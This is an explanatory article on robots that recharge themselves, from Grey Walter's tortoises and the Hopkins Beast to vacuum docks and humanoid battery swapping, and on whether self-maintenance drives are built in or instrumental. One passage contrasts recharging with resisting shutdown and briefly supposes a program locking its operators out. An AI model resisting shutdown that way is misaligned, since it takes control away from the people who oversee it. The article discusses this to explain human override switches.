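# Robots that keep themselves charged, and what they show about self-maintenance drives

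## What it takes for a robot to keep itself running

A self-maintaining robot is a mobile machine that finds its own energy and avoids damage without human help. Engineers have built such machines since 1949, when the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter showed the press two small electromechanical "tortoises". Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, also counts them as the first behaviour-based robots. Household robot vacuum cleaners now routinely return to their chargers.

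A self-maintenance drive is any mechanism or learned tendency that makes an agent act to keep itself supplied and working. It need not involve feeling, so a relay that closes at low voltage and turns a robot towards its charger counts as one. It also need not be a separate part of the machine. The textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* illustrates this with a friend who gets up from a cafeteria table and leaves for class. An onlooker may describe the friend as "avoiding a chair" and then "going to class", but these descriptions do not show that the friend's head contains a chair-avoiding module. Likewise, describing a robot as "going home to feed" does not show that it contains a feeding module.

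Theorists dispute whether a designer must build in a self-maintenance drive or whether one can appear because staying in operation helps the machine do something else. Robots are a good place to look for evidence because an experimenter can inspect the battery gauge, the controller and the scoring rule.

### The energy budget

A robot that carries its own power has an energy store (usually a battery), a drain on that store and an intake that refills it. The drain is physical and continues whether or not the controller detects it. The robot is self-sufficient if its intake at least matches the drain over a long period without anyone's help. A machine powered through a cable is not self-sufficient, no matter how long it runs.

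The budget is hard to balance because most mobile robots cannot work and recharge at the same time. Factory arms wired to the mains and solar-powered machines that charge while they work avoid this problem. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) reduces the situation to a work site and a charger, separated by a distance that takes time and charge to cross. The robot receives reward only at the work site. If it runs out of charge anywhere except at the charger, it stops permanently.

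Their simulated office robot had a battery that held about 2.8 ampere-hours. It drew 2 amperes while driving and 4 while working, charged at 2, and needed about 85 seconds to get from one site to the other. An hour of charging therefore provides enough energy for less than half an hour of work. If the robot fills its battery every time, a full cycle takes a little over two hours, including about 41 minutes of work.

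A robot that recharges itself has to decide when to stop working and go to the charger. Wawerla and Vaughan assume that work is worth more the sooner it is done, and on that assumption the robot has only two rational options. It can work until it has just enough charge to reach the charger, or it can work until the battery is empty and stay where it is. If it leaves for the charger with less charge than the trip needs, it runs out on the way, and if it leaves with more, it delays work for no gain.

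Whether a robot should return to charge or run its battery flat depends on the distance to the charger and on how fast the value of its work falls. Suppose the office robot fills its battery each time and the value of work falls by 0.03 per cent per second, the rate in one of Wawerla and Vaughan's experiments. Skipping the trip home would add about 1 per cent to the first shift's earnings, while returning to charge would add about 11 per cent through later shifts, so the robot should go home. If the value fell a little more than twice as fast, running the battery flat would earn more. Wawerla and Vaughan mention rescue missions as a case where this might happen.

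This model assigns no value to the robot's survival, and the robot recharges when doing so increases the value of its work to the owner. The owner does not care how long the robot lasts, which Wawerla and Vaughan call a key difference between robots and animals.

A robot can also spend too much time charging. *Embodied Cognitive Science* describes a robot that collects soda cans but charges for so long that more cans pile up than it can ever clear. Its battery is charged, but it has an "irrecoverable deficit" in its work. On the chapter's stricter definition, a robot is self-sufficient only if it can avoid such deficits too.

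### Three things people call self-preservation

The phrase "self-preservation" covers keeping the battery charged, avoiding damage, and resisting shutdown. These require different mechanisms, and a robot can do one without the others.

To stay charged, a robot needs some signal that its battery is running down and a way to reach a charger. It also needs sensors for walls, edges or heat if it is to avoid damage. Allen, a robot that Rodney Brooks and colleagues introduced in the late 1980s, had a lowest layer of control that avoided obstacles but did nothing about energy. The layer treated every sonar echo as a repelling force, so with only that layer running, Allen sat in the middle of the room until something approached, then moved away.

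To resist shutdown, a robot needs more than the ability to recharge. Its controller has to detect or predict that someone is about to switch it off, and has to have an action that would prevent this. A rule that reads battery voltage does neither, so a robot can recharge itself and steer round furniture for years and still stop at once when a person presses the button. Regulators treat this combination as normal. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary of European Union rules from the farm-machinery industry's association, covers autonomous machines that travel to charge their own batteries and describes a supervisor who can stop such a machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position. This kind of control is an override, which lets a person stop or redirect the robot regardless of what its controller would otherwise do.

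Conversely, a program on a mains-powered server could in principle lock its operators out without ever having had a battery to keep charged.

Ordinary control of a robot depends on understanding it. *Embodied Cognitive Science* treats autonomy as a matter of degree: the less a person knows about a robot's internal state, the less they can control it, and as the robot learns, its designer's knowledge of it becomes outdated. An override switch that cuts the power works without this knowledge, as long as the robot cannot interfere with the switch.

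For a robot that learns from a score, an empty battery and a pressed off switch can both stop it from earning points. But training that teaches the robot to avoid an empty battery doesn't necessarily teach it anything about the switch, especially if the training included no switch or the robot could do nothing to affect one.

### Feedback and essential variables

The oldest way to keep a quantity steady is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen, and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference. The resulting change in the room affects the next measurement, forming a feedback loop. The chosen temperature is called a set point, and being either above or below it counts as error. Many charging robots use a cruder method called a threshold rule, which switches the robot from work to recharging when the battery falls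 to a set level.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who belonged with Walter to a dining club for early cybernetics enthusiasts, turned the same idea into a general account of survival. His account centers on an organism's essential variables, which Di Paolo (2006) describes as a related set of physiological quantities strongly linked to survival, such as body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake. The organism lives as long as these stay within viable limits.

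Ashby defined survival as a kind of stability, using the example of a mouse facing a cat. Of all the states the mouse could be in, only some are states in which people would still call it a living mouse. The mouse survives the encounter if its state stays within that set, whatever the cat does. The definition applies to anything with states, including a machine that has no desires.

Something has to protect the essential variables from disturbances, and Ashby called it a regulator. It can be passive, like a tortoise's shell, or active, like a fencer who wears no armour and parries each thrust. A robot's padded bumper is a passive regulator, while a controller that detects a falling battery charge and drives the robot to a charger is an active one. For most of these robots, battery charge is the most important essential variable.

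### Where the need for energy enters a design

Designers have put a robot's need for energy in four different places, and the choice affects what anyone can conclude when the robot goes to its charger.

A fixed circuit or rule can send a robot to its charger. For example, a programmer might set a delivery robot to abandon its round and recharge when its battery falls to 20 per cent. Wawerla and Vaughan call a fixed threshold the standard approach in both research and commercial robots. It is simple and anyone can inspect it, but no single threshold suits every task and every distance to the charger.

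Fixed rules fit well into behaviour-based robotics, which builds a robot from simple activities that run in parallel without a central planner. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described these activities as independent, each connected directly to the world through sensing and action, and reported mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. In such a robot, "go to the charger" can be one more activity that takes control of the wheels when the voltage drops.

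The need to stay charged constrains the delivery robot's actions. It may take any parcel by any route, provided that every movement leaves it enough charge to reach a charger. *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019) expresses this constraint mathematically. Let û be the motor command the task requires at a given moment. The controller issues the command u that minimizes ‖u − û‖² while keeping the battery above a minimum, so the robot follows the task's command exactly unless doing so would run the charge too low.

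The method limits how fast the battery may drain as it nears its minimum level, because a robot that waits until it reaches the minimum may be too far from a charger. If h is the charge above the minimum, the controller enforces dh/dt ≥ −γh for some positive constant γ, so the fastest allowed drop shrinks with h and reaches zero when h does. Motor commands affect the charge only indirectly, by changing the robot's position, which determines whether it is charging. A further condition of the same form therefore makes the robot start moving in time. Notomista and Egerstedt also assume that the battery always drains at its fastest rate, which leaves a reserve for unexpected events. The result is a modern form of Ashby's marked set, a region of states that the robot never leaves once inside.

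Treating survival as a constraint can make a robot's task look almost secondary. *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems* (2018) describes robots "programmed to do nothing, subject to task and survivability constraints", and *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines survivability as never being stranded away from a charging station. This can be guaranteed only while the robot can move. In a simulation of six robots in *Resilience and Energy-Awareness in Constraint-Driven-Controlled Multi-Robot Systems* (2022), every robot stayed above the minimum charge except one that broke down away from its station. The energy constraint also pulled working robots off their task.

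A delivery robot can be trained to keep itself charged through rewards, usually by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. After each action, the robot receives a number called the reward. For example, it gains one point for each parcel it delivers and loses ten whenever its battery runs flat. The training procedure adjusts the robot's policy (the mapping from what it perceives to what it does) to increase the total reward over time. Many such procedures estimate the value of a situation, which includes both its immediate reward and the reward likely to follow. Being at a charger may therefore have a high value even if it brings no immediate reward, because a robot with a full battery can go on to deliver more parcels.

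A delivery robot may get points only for delivering parcels, but a flat battery ends its count for the day, so the versions that happen to recharge deliver more. If a habit of recharging appears, it is an instrumental drive, a tendency to stay in operation that exists only because it helps some other goal. The psychologist Masanao Toda imagined this situation in 1961, long before anyone tested it. His "Fungus Eater" is a robot on a distant planet that earns its reward by collecting uranium ore and runs on a local fungus. Eating fungus earns no reward, but everything the robot does, including thinking, uses up its supply, and it dies when the supply runs out.

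Researchers can run such experiments using artificial evolution, which Floreano and Keller (2010) describe in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*. Each robot has a genome, a string of characters that can set the connection strengths of a small neural network, which turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. The first genomes are random. Researchers test every robot, score it with a fitness function, copy the genomes of the best with some mixing and random changes, and test again.

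Evolved robots can acquire habits that the score used to select them doesn't specify. In one experiment, three populations of 80 had to move efficiently through a looping maze. The robots were round and could drive equally well in either direction, but six of their eight distance sensors were on one side. Within 100 generations, most of them drove without collisions, and the best in every population drove with the six sensors in front, since robots that drove the other way hit more corners. They also settled at about half their top speed, because the sensors refreshed too slowly for anything faster.

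Selection for a task does not always favour survival. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* warns that scoring robots on their task alone can be counterproductive when the task requires behaviour at odds with the environment.

What happens after the battery dies also matters. In a standard teaching example of reinforcement learning, a robot collects empty cans with a battery that is either high or low. It gains 1 for each can, loses 3 whenever it runs flat and someone has to rescue it, and gains nothing for recharging. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* computes the best policy. With the basic settings, the robot should search for cans when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. If the penalty for rescue is set to zero, searching on a low battery becomes exactly as good as recharging,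 because the rescuer brings the robot back with a full battery.

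## Grey Walter's tortoises, 1949 to 1951

Grey Walter's tortoises had no program and received no reward, so any effect of a failing battery on their behaviour had to come from the wiring. Walter had not set out to build a machine that could keep itself going. He headed the physiology department of the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where he recorded the brain's electrical activity, and he suspected that rich behaviour depends less on the number of nerve cells than on how they connect. Holland reproduces his reasoning for two cells, A and B, which can behave in seven ways: neither is active, only A is active, only B is active, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other.

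Walter built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, at home with his wife Vivian between 1948 and 1949. In February 1948 the *Daily Express* reported that he had a robot tortoise that came to heel and disliked men, and he had to explain that he had not made one yet, according to press cuttings collected in the web history *M. speculatrix*. He described the finished machines in "An Imitation of Life" (*Scientific American*, May 1950) and at greater length in his book *The Living Brain* (1953). He gave them the mock species name *Machina speculatrix* for their habit of exploring.

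### One eye, two valves, two relays

Each tortoise had three wheels. The front wheel both drove and steered, and a photocell (a light sensor) sat on top of the steering column, so it always faced the way the wheel pointed. One motor drove the wheel and another turned the column, always in the same direction. A shell hung over the mechanism on a rubber mounting, and any knock or slope that shifted the shell closed a switch underneath.

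Two valves, or vacuum tubes, in which a small voltage controls a larger current, connected the sensors to the motors. Each valve operated a relay, an electrical switch that powered the driving motor when the relay was on and the steering motor when it was off. Relay 1 supplied power through a headlamp bulb and a resistor, which roughly halved it, while relay 2 supplied full power.

In the dark, valve 1 passes its full current and holds relay 1 on. Light on the photocell reduces that current. A moderate light does not reduce it enough to release relay 1, but valve 2 amplifies the change and switches relay 2 on. A bright light reduces the current enough to release relay 1. *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to Walter's *The Living Brain* (1953), gives the resulting motor speeds. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a website on the surviving machines and their replicas, explains how the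 relays produce those speeds.

| Behaviour | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring in the dark | on | off | half speed | full speed |
| Approaching a moderate light | on | on | full speed | stopped |
| Turning from a bright light | off | on | full speed | half speed |
| Working free of an obstacle | alternates | alternates | alternates, half and full | alternates, full and half |

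While exploring, the tortoise creeps forward with its front wheel constantly turning, so it travels in loops and the photocell sweeps the room. When the photocell detects a moderate light, the steering stops and the robot speeds up. The robot is seldom pointing straight at the light then, so it drifts off line until the photocell loses the light. The steering motor then swings the wheel through most of a circle to find it again. Each correction aims the robot a little better. Walter conceded in operating notes from about 1960, which Holland found in the institute's archives, that this "often looks clumsy".

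The coupling between the valves made the tortoise respond only briefly to faint lights. A distant lamp stopped the steering for just a moment, during which the tortoise moved slightly closer before resuming its search. On the next sweep the pause lasted longer. Near the lamp, relay 2 stayed on for as long as the photocell faced the light.

A lamp's apparent brightness varies with the inverse square of the distance, so it rises steeply as the tortoise gets close. In Walter's example, a lamp just bright enough to attract the tortoise from four feet away appears four times as bright at two feet. At some point the light is bright enough to release relay 1, the steering motor restarts at half speed, and the tortoise curves away before it hits the lamp.

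When an obstacle displaced the shell, the switch connected the output of valve 2 to the input of valve 1, turning the amplifier into an oscillator. The relays then alternated about once a second between their settings for darkness and bright light. Walter chose the timing so that the robot steered hard and pushed gently for about a third of each cycle, then pushed hard and steered gently for the rest. Light could not attract the robot while the circuit oscillated. The oscillation continued for a moment after contact ended, which helped the robot get clear.

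The tortoises' obstacle avoidance took priority over their responses to light. In *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden considers Walter's analysis of this ranking equivalent to the layered control of later behaviour-based robots. The combined behaviours could look purposeful. A tortoise that wandered among lightweight objects gradually pushed them aside, and sometimes seemed to have arranged them neatly along the wall. The circuit had no mechanism for tidying, and Walter offered the result as an example of how simple reflexes can produce apparently refined behaviour.

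### How a weak battery was meant to send Elsie home

A person had to plug the charger into sockets at Elmer's back, but Elsie could recharge automatically. As her battery ran down, the gain of her valve amplifier fell, so the same light had less effect on the relays. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch, and the lamp kept Elsie out until the gain had fallen far enough.

Suppose Elsie starts with a full battery. The hutch lamp attracts it from across the room, but near the entrance the light is bright enough to release relay 1, so Elsie turns away and keeps exploring. As the battery drains, the gain drops, until even the light at the entrance cannot release relay 1. The lamp then has the effect of a moderate light, and Elsie drives in. There the charger connects and cuts off the motors. Pierre de Latil, a French writer on cybernetics who described the tortoises in the 1950s,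 put the point of release from the charger at 7 volts. Once the motors have power again, the gain is back to normal, the lamp is too bright, and Elsie leaves.

No component in this scheme represents hunger or a goal of surviving. Elsie has no battery gauge, and nothing in the circuit compares the charge with a target or switches the robot into a "go home" mode. The threshold rules in later robots at least contain a number that someone chose to mean "low". In Elsie, the battery affects the approach to the lamp because it powers the amplifier, and the approach leads to a charger because Walter put one behind the lamp. Without the hutch, a tortoise with a weak battery would still drive up to any bright lamp, but it would not recharge.

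The tortoise still has a self-maintenance drive, at least when its hutch is in the room. Walter called this "internal stability". He derived the robots' names from "electromechanical robots, light-sensitive, with internal and external stability".

A magazine article by K. H. Fletcher, published in July 1951 and reprinted in *Grey Walter's Tortoises*, explained the same behaviour differently. Fletcher wrote that a tortoise with a failing battery might not have enough power to run its steering motor. The bright lamp would release relay 1 as usual, but the motor would not turn the robot away. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* raises the possibility that Fletcher saw the effect and guessed at the cause. The headlamp should have shown which explanation was right, but there is no sign that anyone checked it. With the wiring Walter published, the bulb goes out if relay 1 stays on during the approach, but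 it should glow, perhaps dimly, if relay 1 has released and the steering motor has stalled.

Anyone could stop a tortoise using a lever at its back, and the circuit could not detect that someone was about to do so. The robot recoiled from fingers that pushed its shell, but it recoiled from a chair leg in the same way.

### Whether the cycle ever ran

Popular accounts usually present Elsie's recharging as fact. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2020 that a tortoise with low batteries went to its hutch and recharged there. The Science Museum Group's *centuries of robotic animals* gives a similar account of Elsie, and the magazine Nautilus repeated the story in 2026.

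Holland searched the institute's archives and found no record that any tortoise ever completed the cycle. In *The Living Brain*, Walter called the arrangement "very far from perfect" and wrote that, left to themselves, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside". He expected them to use up their energy looking for light, or struggling with obstacles and with each other. The hutch's history also suggests that self-charging had little success. The lamp set fire to the first hutch, and although the replacement had a lamp, nobody ever fitted it with a new charger. The first self-charging robot with a documented endurance run was the Hopkins automaton of the 1960s.

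A BBC newsreel from early 1950, the only film of Elmer and Elsie known to Holland, contributed to the legend. It ends with Elsie driving straight to the hutch while the narrator says that the tortoise runs home automatically when its batteries begin to fail. A tortoise steering itself does not drive straight, because it keeps losing the light and swinging round to find it. Holland concludes that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering. Part of the film also runs at double speed, and in it one tortoise's obstacle avoidance does not work.

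A set of photographs provides better evidence. In late 1949 or early 1950, Walter, or someone working with him, fixed lighted candles to the tortoises' backs and left the camera shutter open in a darkened room, so that each flame traced the robot's path. Two of the photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, once from the right and once from the left. The paths differ in shape, as expected for a machine whose steering turns only one way. The photographs establish that the lamp could guide Elsie through the door.

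But the line of candlelight in these two pictures does not show how much charge the battery had. Elsie may have gone in because its battery was low, or because the lamp was too dim that evening to repel it at any charge. The typed captions, from 1953 or later, describe the pictures as "simple goal-seeking" and do not mention a falling battery charge. Holland takes this as a sign that the idea of internal stability had faded by then.

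The recharging scheme depends on bright light repelling the tortoises, so that a fully charged one leaves the hutch, but the photographs do not clearly show this repulsion either. One picture shows Elsie circling a lamp at a distance, which the caption describes as a search for the best level of light. Holland points out that a tortoise that kept losing its aim and searching again could have left the same trace. The candles that recorded the tortoises' paths also affected those paths. In one picture, Elsie spends some time chasing the reflection of its own candle in a polished fire-screen.

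Elmer and Elsie cannot be tested to settle the matter, because they disappeared after 1951 and were probably scrapped. That year Walter's technician, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, built six sturdier tortoises, three of which were shown at the Festival of Britain. Holland found one of the six in 1995, packed inside a hutch, and restored it to working order, but it was too fragile for long experiments. His team modelled two replicas on it, Ninja and Amy, and demonstrated them in Granada that July. *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, from the University of the West of England, expresses confidence that the replicas reproduce the original behaviour accurately.

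According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises*, nobody saw the restored tortoise approach a bright light because its battery was low, and nobody has got the replicas to do so. It suggests that the relays may only need fine adjustment and the room the right amount of background light. These failures are evidence against Walter's recharging scheme, but weaker evidence than they might seem, because the 1951 machines used a different pair of valves from Elsie's. The replicas also have modern motors, because the originals gave so much trouble. If Fletcher was right that the effect came from a steering motor stalling on a weak battery, better motors would make it harder to reproduce.

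The lamp worked as a guide, and the hutch had a charger, part of which is visible at the back in photographs. But the claim that a tortoise went out, ran low, came back, charged and left again without help rests on Walter's description of what the circuit should do.

The tortoises would not have been self-sufficient even if their recharging cycle had worked perfectly. Their valves needed a separate 45-volt battery, a type made for hearing aids. The hutch seems to have charged only the 6-volt battery that ran the motors, so a person would eventually have had to replace the 45-volt one.

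### One quantity and one cue

Walter's design uses few parts. The robot's behaviour changes with the charge in its battery, so it needs no separate gauge that could become inaccurate and no rule for deciding when to recharge. A single component, the amplifier, makes the robot avoid the hutch when its battery is full and approach it when the battery is low.

The same simple design keeps no charge in reserve for finding the hutch. The charge at which the lamp stops repelling the robot depends on the valves, the relay contacts and the brightness of the bulb, not on the robot's distance from the hutch. A tortoise far from the hutch therefore gets no earlier warning than one nearby. A low battery only allows the robot to enter the hutch, and it must still come across the light while wandering in loops.

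Falling gain probably also made the hutch harder to find. A weaker amplifier needs more light to switch relay 2 on, just as it needs more to release relay 1. If a lamp attracts a fully charged tortoise from four feet, and the weakened valves need twice as much light, the inverse-square law reduces that distance to about 2.8 feet. The loss may have been greater, because the approach signal passes through both valves, while the signal for turning away passes through only one.

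The scheme also depends on light indicating a charging point. Boden recounts that at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, a tortoise kept heading for women's legs, presumably because their nylon stockings reflected the light. When someone asked Walter why the machine kept moving from light to light, he replied that in a world with several charging points it would do well not to get stuck at one. A tortoise could rely on brightness alone in such a world, but in a house with one hutch, a tortoise with a failing battery could just as easily use up its last charge heading for a reading lamp.

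## Recharging at a fixed battery level: the Hopkins automaton and household vacuum robots

Unlike Elsie, the Hopkins automaton of the early 1960s measured its own battery and changed its behaviour when the battery reached a preset level. Engineers at the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, in Maryland, built it only to roam the laboratory's corridors and recharge from ordinary wall outlets. The web page *Hopkins Beast Autonomous Robot Mod II (with Vision)* reproduces letters in which Ron McConnell, who joined the project as a student engineer in 1963, recalls that the robots' mission was to survive in the hallways without outside help.

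### Finding an outlet by touch

The engineers called their first model Mod I. *The Mobile Automaton*, a short article in the September-October 1962 issue of the laboratory's *APL Technical Digest*, explains how it worked. The robot moved along a wall at six inches a second, holding a retractable arm against it. Two microswitches, which close at a light touch, kept the end of the arm in contact with the wall. Two more were placed to detect the outline of an outlet's cover plate.

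When the charge in its silver-cadmium batteries fell to the preset level, the robot tried to plug into the next outlet it came to. It stopped at the cover plate, and a motor pushed two prongs into the socket. If current flowed, the robot stayed until its ammeter showed a sufficient charge, then withdrew the prongs and moved on. If no current flowed, it withdrew the prongs immediately and looked for another outlet. The robot needed this check because its switches could detect only the shape of an outlet, not whether it was live.

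Other switches detected hazards. A bumper at the front made the robot back away from obstacles and turn. Four sensors rested on the floor just ahead of the wheels. At the top of a staircase they dropped, which made the robot stop, back up and turn. The arm also had to get past door frames, vending machines and banisters. An obstruction pushed the arm's support inwards and closed a switch that made the robot pull the arm in. If the arm then caught behind a pipe, the support tilted outwards and closed a different switch.

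The control circuits received all this as 17 on-off signals and produced six on-off outputs, which determined everything the robot did. The inputs had 131,072 possible combinations and the outputs only 64, so many different situations led to the same action.

Mod I once ran on its own for 21 hours. It circled two halls and two connecting corridors and recharged about 25 times from four outlets, or roughly once every 50 minutes. It could use few of the building's other outlets because its arm could reach only those at one height. This run is far better evidence than anything that survives for Elsie, because the engineers counted the hours and recharges and had not altered the corridors to help the robot.

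### What sonar and a camera added

Mod II, which the press named the Beast, was larger and cylindrical. At first it also relied on touch, but its arm could move up and down to find the top and bottom of a cover plate, so it could use outlets at different heights. Some of the laboratory's sockets were upside down, so if the prongs didn't go in, the robot tried again at the height for an inverted socket. If they went in but no current flowed, a function the engineers called THWIT, for "The Hell With It", unplugged the robot and made it move on.

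The engineers then added sonar, using ultrasonic parts from Zenith television remote controls. Mod II could now travel down the middle of a corridor and steer round people, and it needed the wall only when it was looking for power. Last, they added a video camera that picked out rectangles with the proportions of an outlet cover plate, even from across the hall, whereas Mod I could detect an outlet only when its arm passed over one. The Computer History Museum's *The Beast* instead describes photocells that searched for black outlets. McConnell's account is more reliable because he worked on the machine, and a laboratory photograph from March 1965 shows the camera tube.

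The additions caused new faults. In early tests the sonar lost control of the robot in one part of a hall where both walls were too far away. *Hopkins Beast Autonomous Robot Mod II (Pre-Vision)* reprints an article by a *Mechanix Illustrated* reporter who visited in 1964. The reporter went to the cafeteria while the robot charged, and came back to find that it had left the outlet early and was blundering about. Its circuits heated up during charging and worked abnormally until they cooled. In Ashby's terms, the robot had at least two essential variables, charge and temperature, and its recharging rule maintained the charge but let the circuits overheat.

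Mod II's battery lasted about three hours. The robot's longest run was 40.6 hours and ended with a simple mechanical failure. That run may not have been continuous, because the same reporter found that the engineers had taken the robot off an outlet on a Friday, in the middle of a survival test, and put it back on the Monday to resume. Mod II ran for 1,929 hours in total and spent 1,669 of them, or about 87 per cent, charging.

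Only a robot with no task can operate that way. According to McConnell, Johnson Wax sent people to ask whether a robot floor waxer was feasible, but the laboratory's money ran out and the project ended. Eduardo Torres-Jara later built a robot for a master's thesis at MIT in 2002 that recognised wall outlets in camera images and plugged itself in, according to the robotics website Hizook. Makers of household robots chose the easier method of giving the robot a special charger that it could detect from a distance.

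### How a vacuum robot docks

By 2013, people were buying at least 2.7 million domestic robots a year, many of them floor cleaners, up from 1.05 million in 2009 (Vaussard, 2015, *A Holistic Approach to Energy Harvesting for Indoor Robots*). iRobot, the American company that makes the Roomba vacuum, applied for its first docking patent, *Autonomous robot auto-docking and energy management systems and methods*, in January 2004 and received it in February 2008. A later application with the same title (Cohen, Ozick and colleagues, 2017) describes the docking method in detail. A patent covers many possible versions of a machine, so a given product may not work exactly as described.

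Cohen and colleagues' robot divides its battery charge into three ranges, though they give no percentages for the boundaries. The dock surrounds itself with an infrared signal, and when the charge is high the robot turns away from that signal so that it doesn't knock the dock out of place. In the middle range the robot keeps vacuuming, but follows the dock's signals in if it comes across them. When the charge is low, it can switch off the vacuum to save energy and actively search for the dock, for example by following walls instead of cleaning in spirals. To estimate its charge, the robot can measure voltage, count the current going in and out, or use a timer.

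Walter wanted Elsie to make the same switch from avoiding the charger to approaching it, but relied on its weakening amplifier to produce the change. In the vacuum robot, a program makes the switch at a chosen battery level, and the charger's coded infrared signal is much harder to confuse with a reading lamp.

For the final approach, the dock sends out two narrower infrared beams side by side, each with a different code. Cohen and colleagues label them red and green. The robot steers to keep the red beam on its right and the green beam on its left, and it drives straight ahead where the two overlap.

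The dock then checks that the object touching its contacts is the robot and not a pet or a coin. It holds the contacts at 5 volts and allows no more than a thousandth of an ampere to flow, which is harmless. The robot's contacts have a known electrical resistance, which pulls the voltage down into an expected range. The dock supplies charging power, at up to about 22 volts and 1.25 amperes, only after it measures a voltage in that range. The robot detects the higher voltage and stops its wheels. The dock keeps checking that the robot is there, and can cut the power if someone knocks the robot loose.

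How long the robot charges can depend on how much work is left. If only a small part of the room remains, it may charge briefly and go back to finish. If it has already cleaned the room, it charges fully and waits for the next job.

### How often docking fails

Docking can fail at any of these steps. Silverman, Nies and colleagues (2002) built a docking station for the Pioneer 2DX research robot, and their software had to handle docking errors as well as monitor the battery voltage. In *Probabilistic Recharging Model in Uncertain Environments*, Song and Sun point out that even a carefully developed robot will sometimes fail to dock, and propose including that uncertainty in the robot's plans.

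A small failure rate matters because a robot docks so often. Suppose a vacuum robot docks successfully 99 times in 100 and a single failure leaves it stranded. If it docks once a day, its chance of getting through 100 days is only about 37 per cent. If it can back away and try once more after a failure, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the chance rises to about 99 per cent.

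That second figure holds only for failures caused by chance, such as a slightly crooked approach. If the contacts are dirty or someone has unplugged the dock, the second attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. The Hopkins robots had an advantage because they left a dead socket and went to a different one, whereas most homes have only one dock.

### Why the rule needs two levels

A threshold rule needs one battery level that sends the robot to charge and a higher one at which it stops charging. The second level must be higher because the robot uses charge travelling between its charger and its work. Wawerla and Vaughan's simulated office robot uses about 1.7 per cent of a full battery on each such trip.

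Suppose the robot heads for its charger when its battery falls to 20 per cent and leaves as soon as the battery is back at 20 per cent. It arrives with a little over 18 per cent, charges for under a minute and a half, and sets off. Driving away immediately takes the charge below 20 per cent, so the robot turns round and never does any work, although it never runs out of energy.

A gap between the levels fixes this, but a narrow gap wastes time on travel. If the robot stops charging at 25 per cent, it works for about 83 seconds in each ten-minute cycle, or 14 per cent of the time. If it charges fully, it works for about 33 minutes in each cycle of an hour and three-quarters, or 32 per cent of the time.

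A robot need not fully charge its battery before returning to work. Wawerla and Vaughan found that when work loses value with delay, a robot can get more value from its work by leaving the charger early. They noted that robotics researchers had generally assumed the opposite. The robot needs at least enough charge for the trip out, some work and the trip back.

Mod I went to an outlet when the charge in its cells fell to a set level, and left when its ammeter reached a set reading. Elsie's circuit was supposed to produce a similar gap between the battery levels at which it started and stopped recharging, but without explicit levels, since the charger held the tortoise until its battery had recovered.

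### Where a fixed level fails

The lower level is meant to get the robot back to its station in time. In *Autonomous machine for docking with a docking station and method for docking*, Abramson and Gandel (2005) say the robot should find its station and dock before its battery runs out, though whether it can do so depends on more than the battery.

A fixed battery level doesn't account for the robot's distance from its charger. With 20 per cent of its charge left, the office robot can drive for about 17 minutes. The trip to its charger takes 85 seconds, so it stops work with about twelve times the energy it needs to get there. In a building where the charger is 20 minutes away, the same setting would leave the robot without power before it arrived. An engineer who knows the longest possible trip can set the level to cover it, but then the robot stops work too early whenever it is closer to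 the charger.

A robot that tracks its position can do better than recharging at a fixed battery level, because it can estimate the energy it needs to get home. Vaussard measured seven robot vacuums and found that mapping raised power use only slightly and greatly shortened cleaning, so the job took less energy overall.

Old batteries cause a less visible failure. Suppose the robot measures the charge it uses and subtracts it from the charge the battery held when new. After a few years the battery may have lost 30 per cent of its capacity. It will then be empty when the gauge still shows 30 per cent, and a rule that sends the robot home at 20 per cent will never take effect. Timers have the same weakness. Wawerla and Vaughan describe them as usually easier to build but less accurate, because they depend on a model of the battery.

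However well someone has set the battery level, the rule fails when the dock is blocked. The low battery sends the robot to search, the search uses up the remaining charge, and the rule includes no other action. Cohen and colleagues suggest sounding an alarm at a critical level, which amounts to asking a person for help, or retracing the route since the last charge, which helps only if the robot has lost track of the dock. A robot run by a language model later also encountered a dock that did not work.

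A level that adjusts to circumstances avoids some of these problems. In an earlier study of a surveying task, Wawerla and Vaughan found that an adjustable threshold let the robot do more work than a fixed one, and that a method that calculated the best time to refuel did much better than either. In a flat with one dock a minute away, though, the waste from recharging earlier than necessary matters very little to the owner.

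### Robots that change their own batteries

The latest humanoid robots shorten the recharging stop by swapping a flat battery for a charged one. Shorter stops are useful because these robots run down quickly. UBTECH, a Chinese manufacturer, told critics of one of its robots that full-size humanoids usually run for only two to four hours, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026).

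UBTECH's Walker S2, introduced in 2025, walks to a station, removes a battery with its hands and replaces it with one from the charger. UBTECH says the swap takes under three minutes. The robot carries two batteries and can run on one, so it stays on while it changes the other.

UBTECH's Walker S2 goes to swap or charge its battery when it runs low, as *UBTech Walker S2 Swaps Batteries Autonomously* describes. Its software chooses between the two based on how urgent the robot's tasks are, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). UBTECH's product page doesn't give the battery percentage that triggers the trip, but the design still looks like the threshold rule, because task urgency affects only whether the robot swaps or charges.

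The American company Boston Dynamics described a similar cycle when it announced the product version of its humanoid robot, Atlas. When its battery runs low, Atlas is supposed to walk to a charging station, exchange its batteries and go back to work. The company says the battery lasts four hours and the exchange takes under three minutes.

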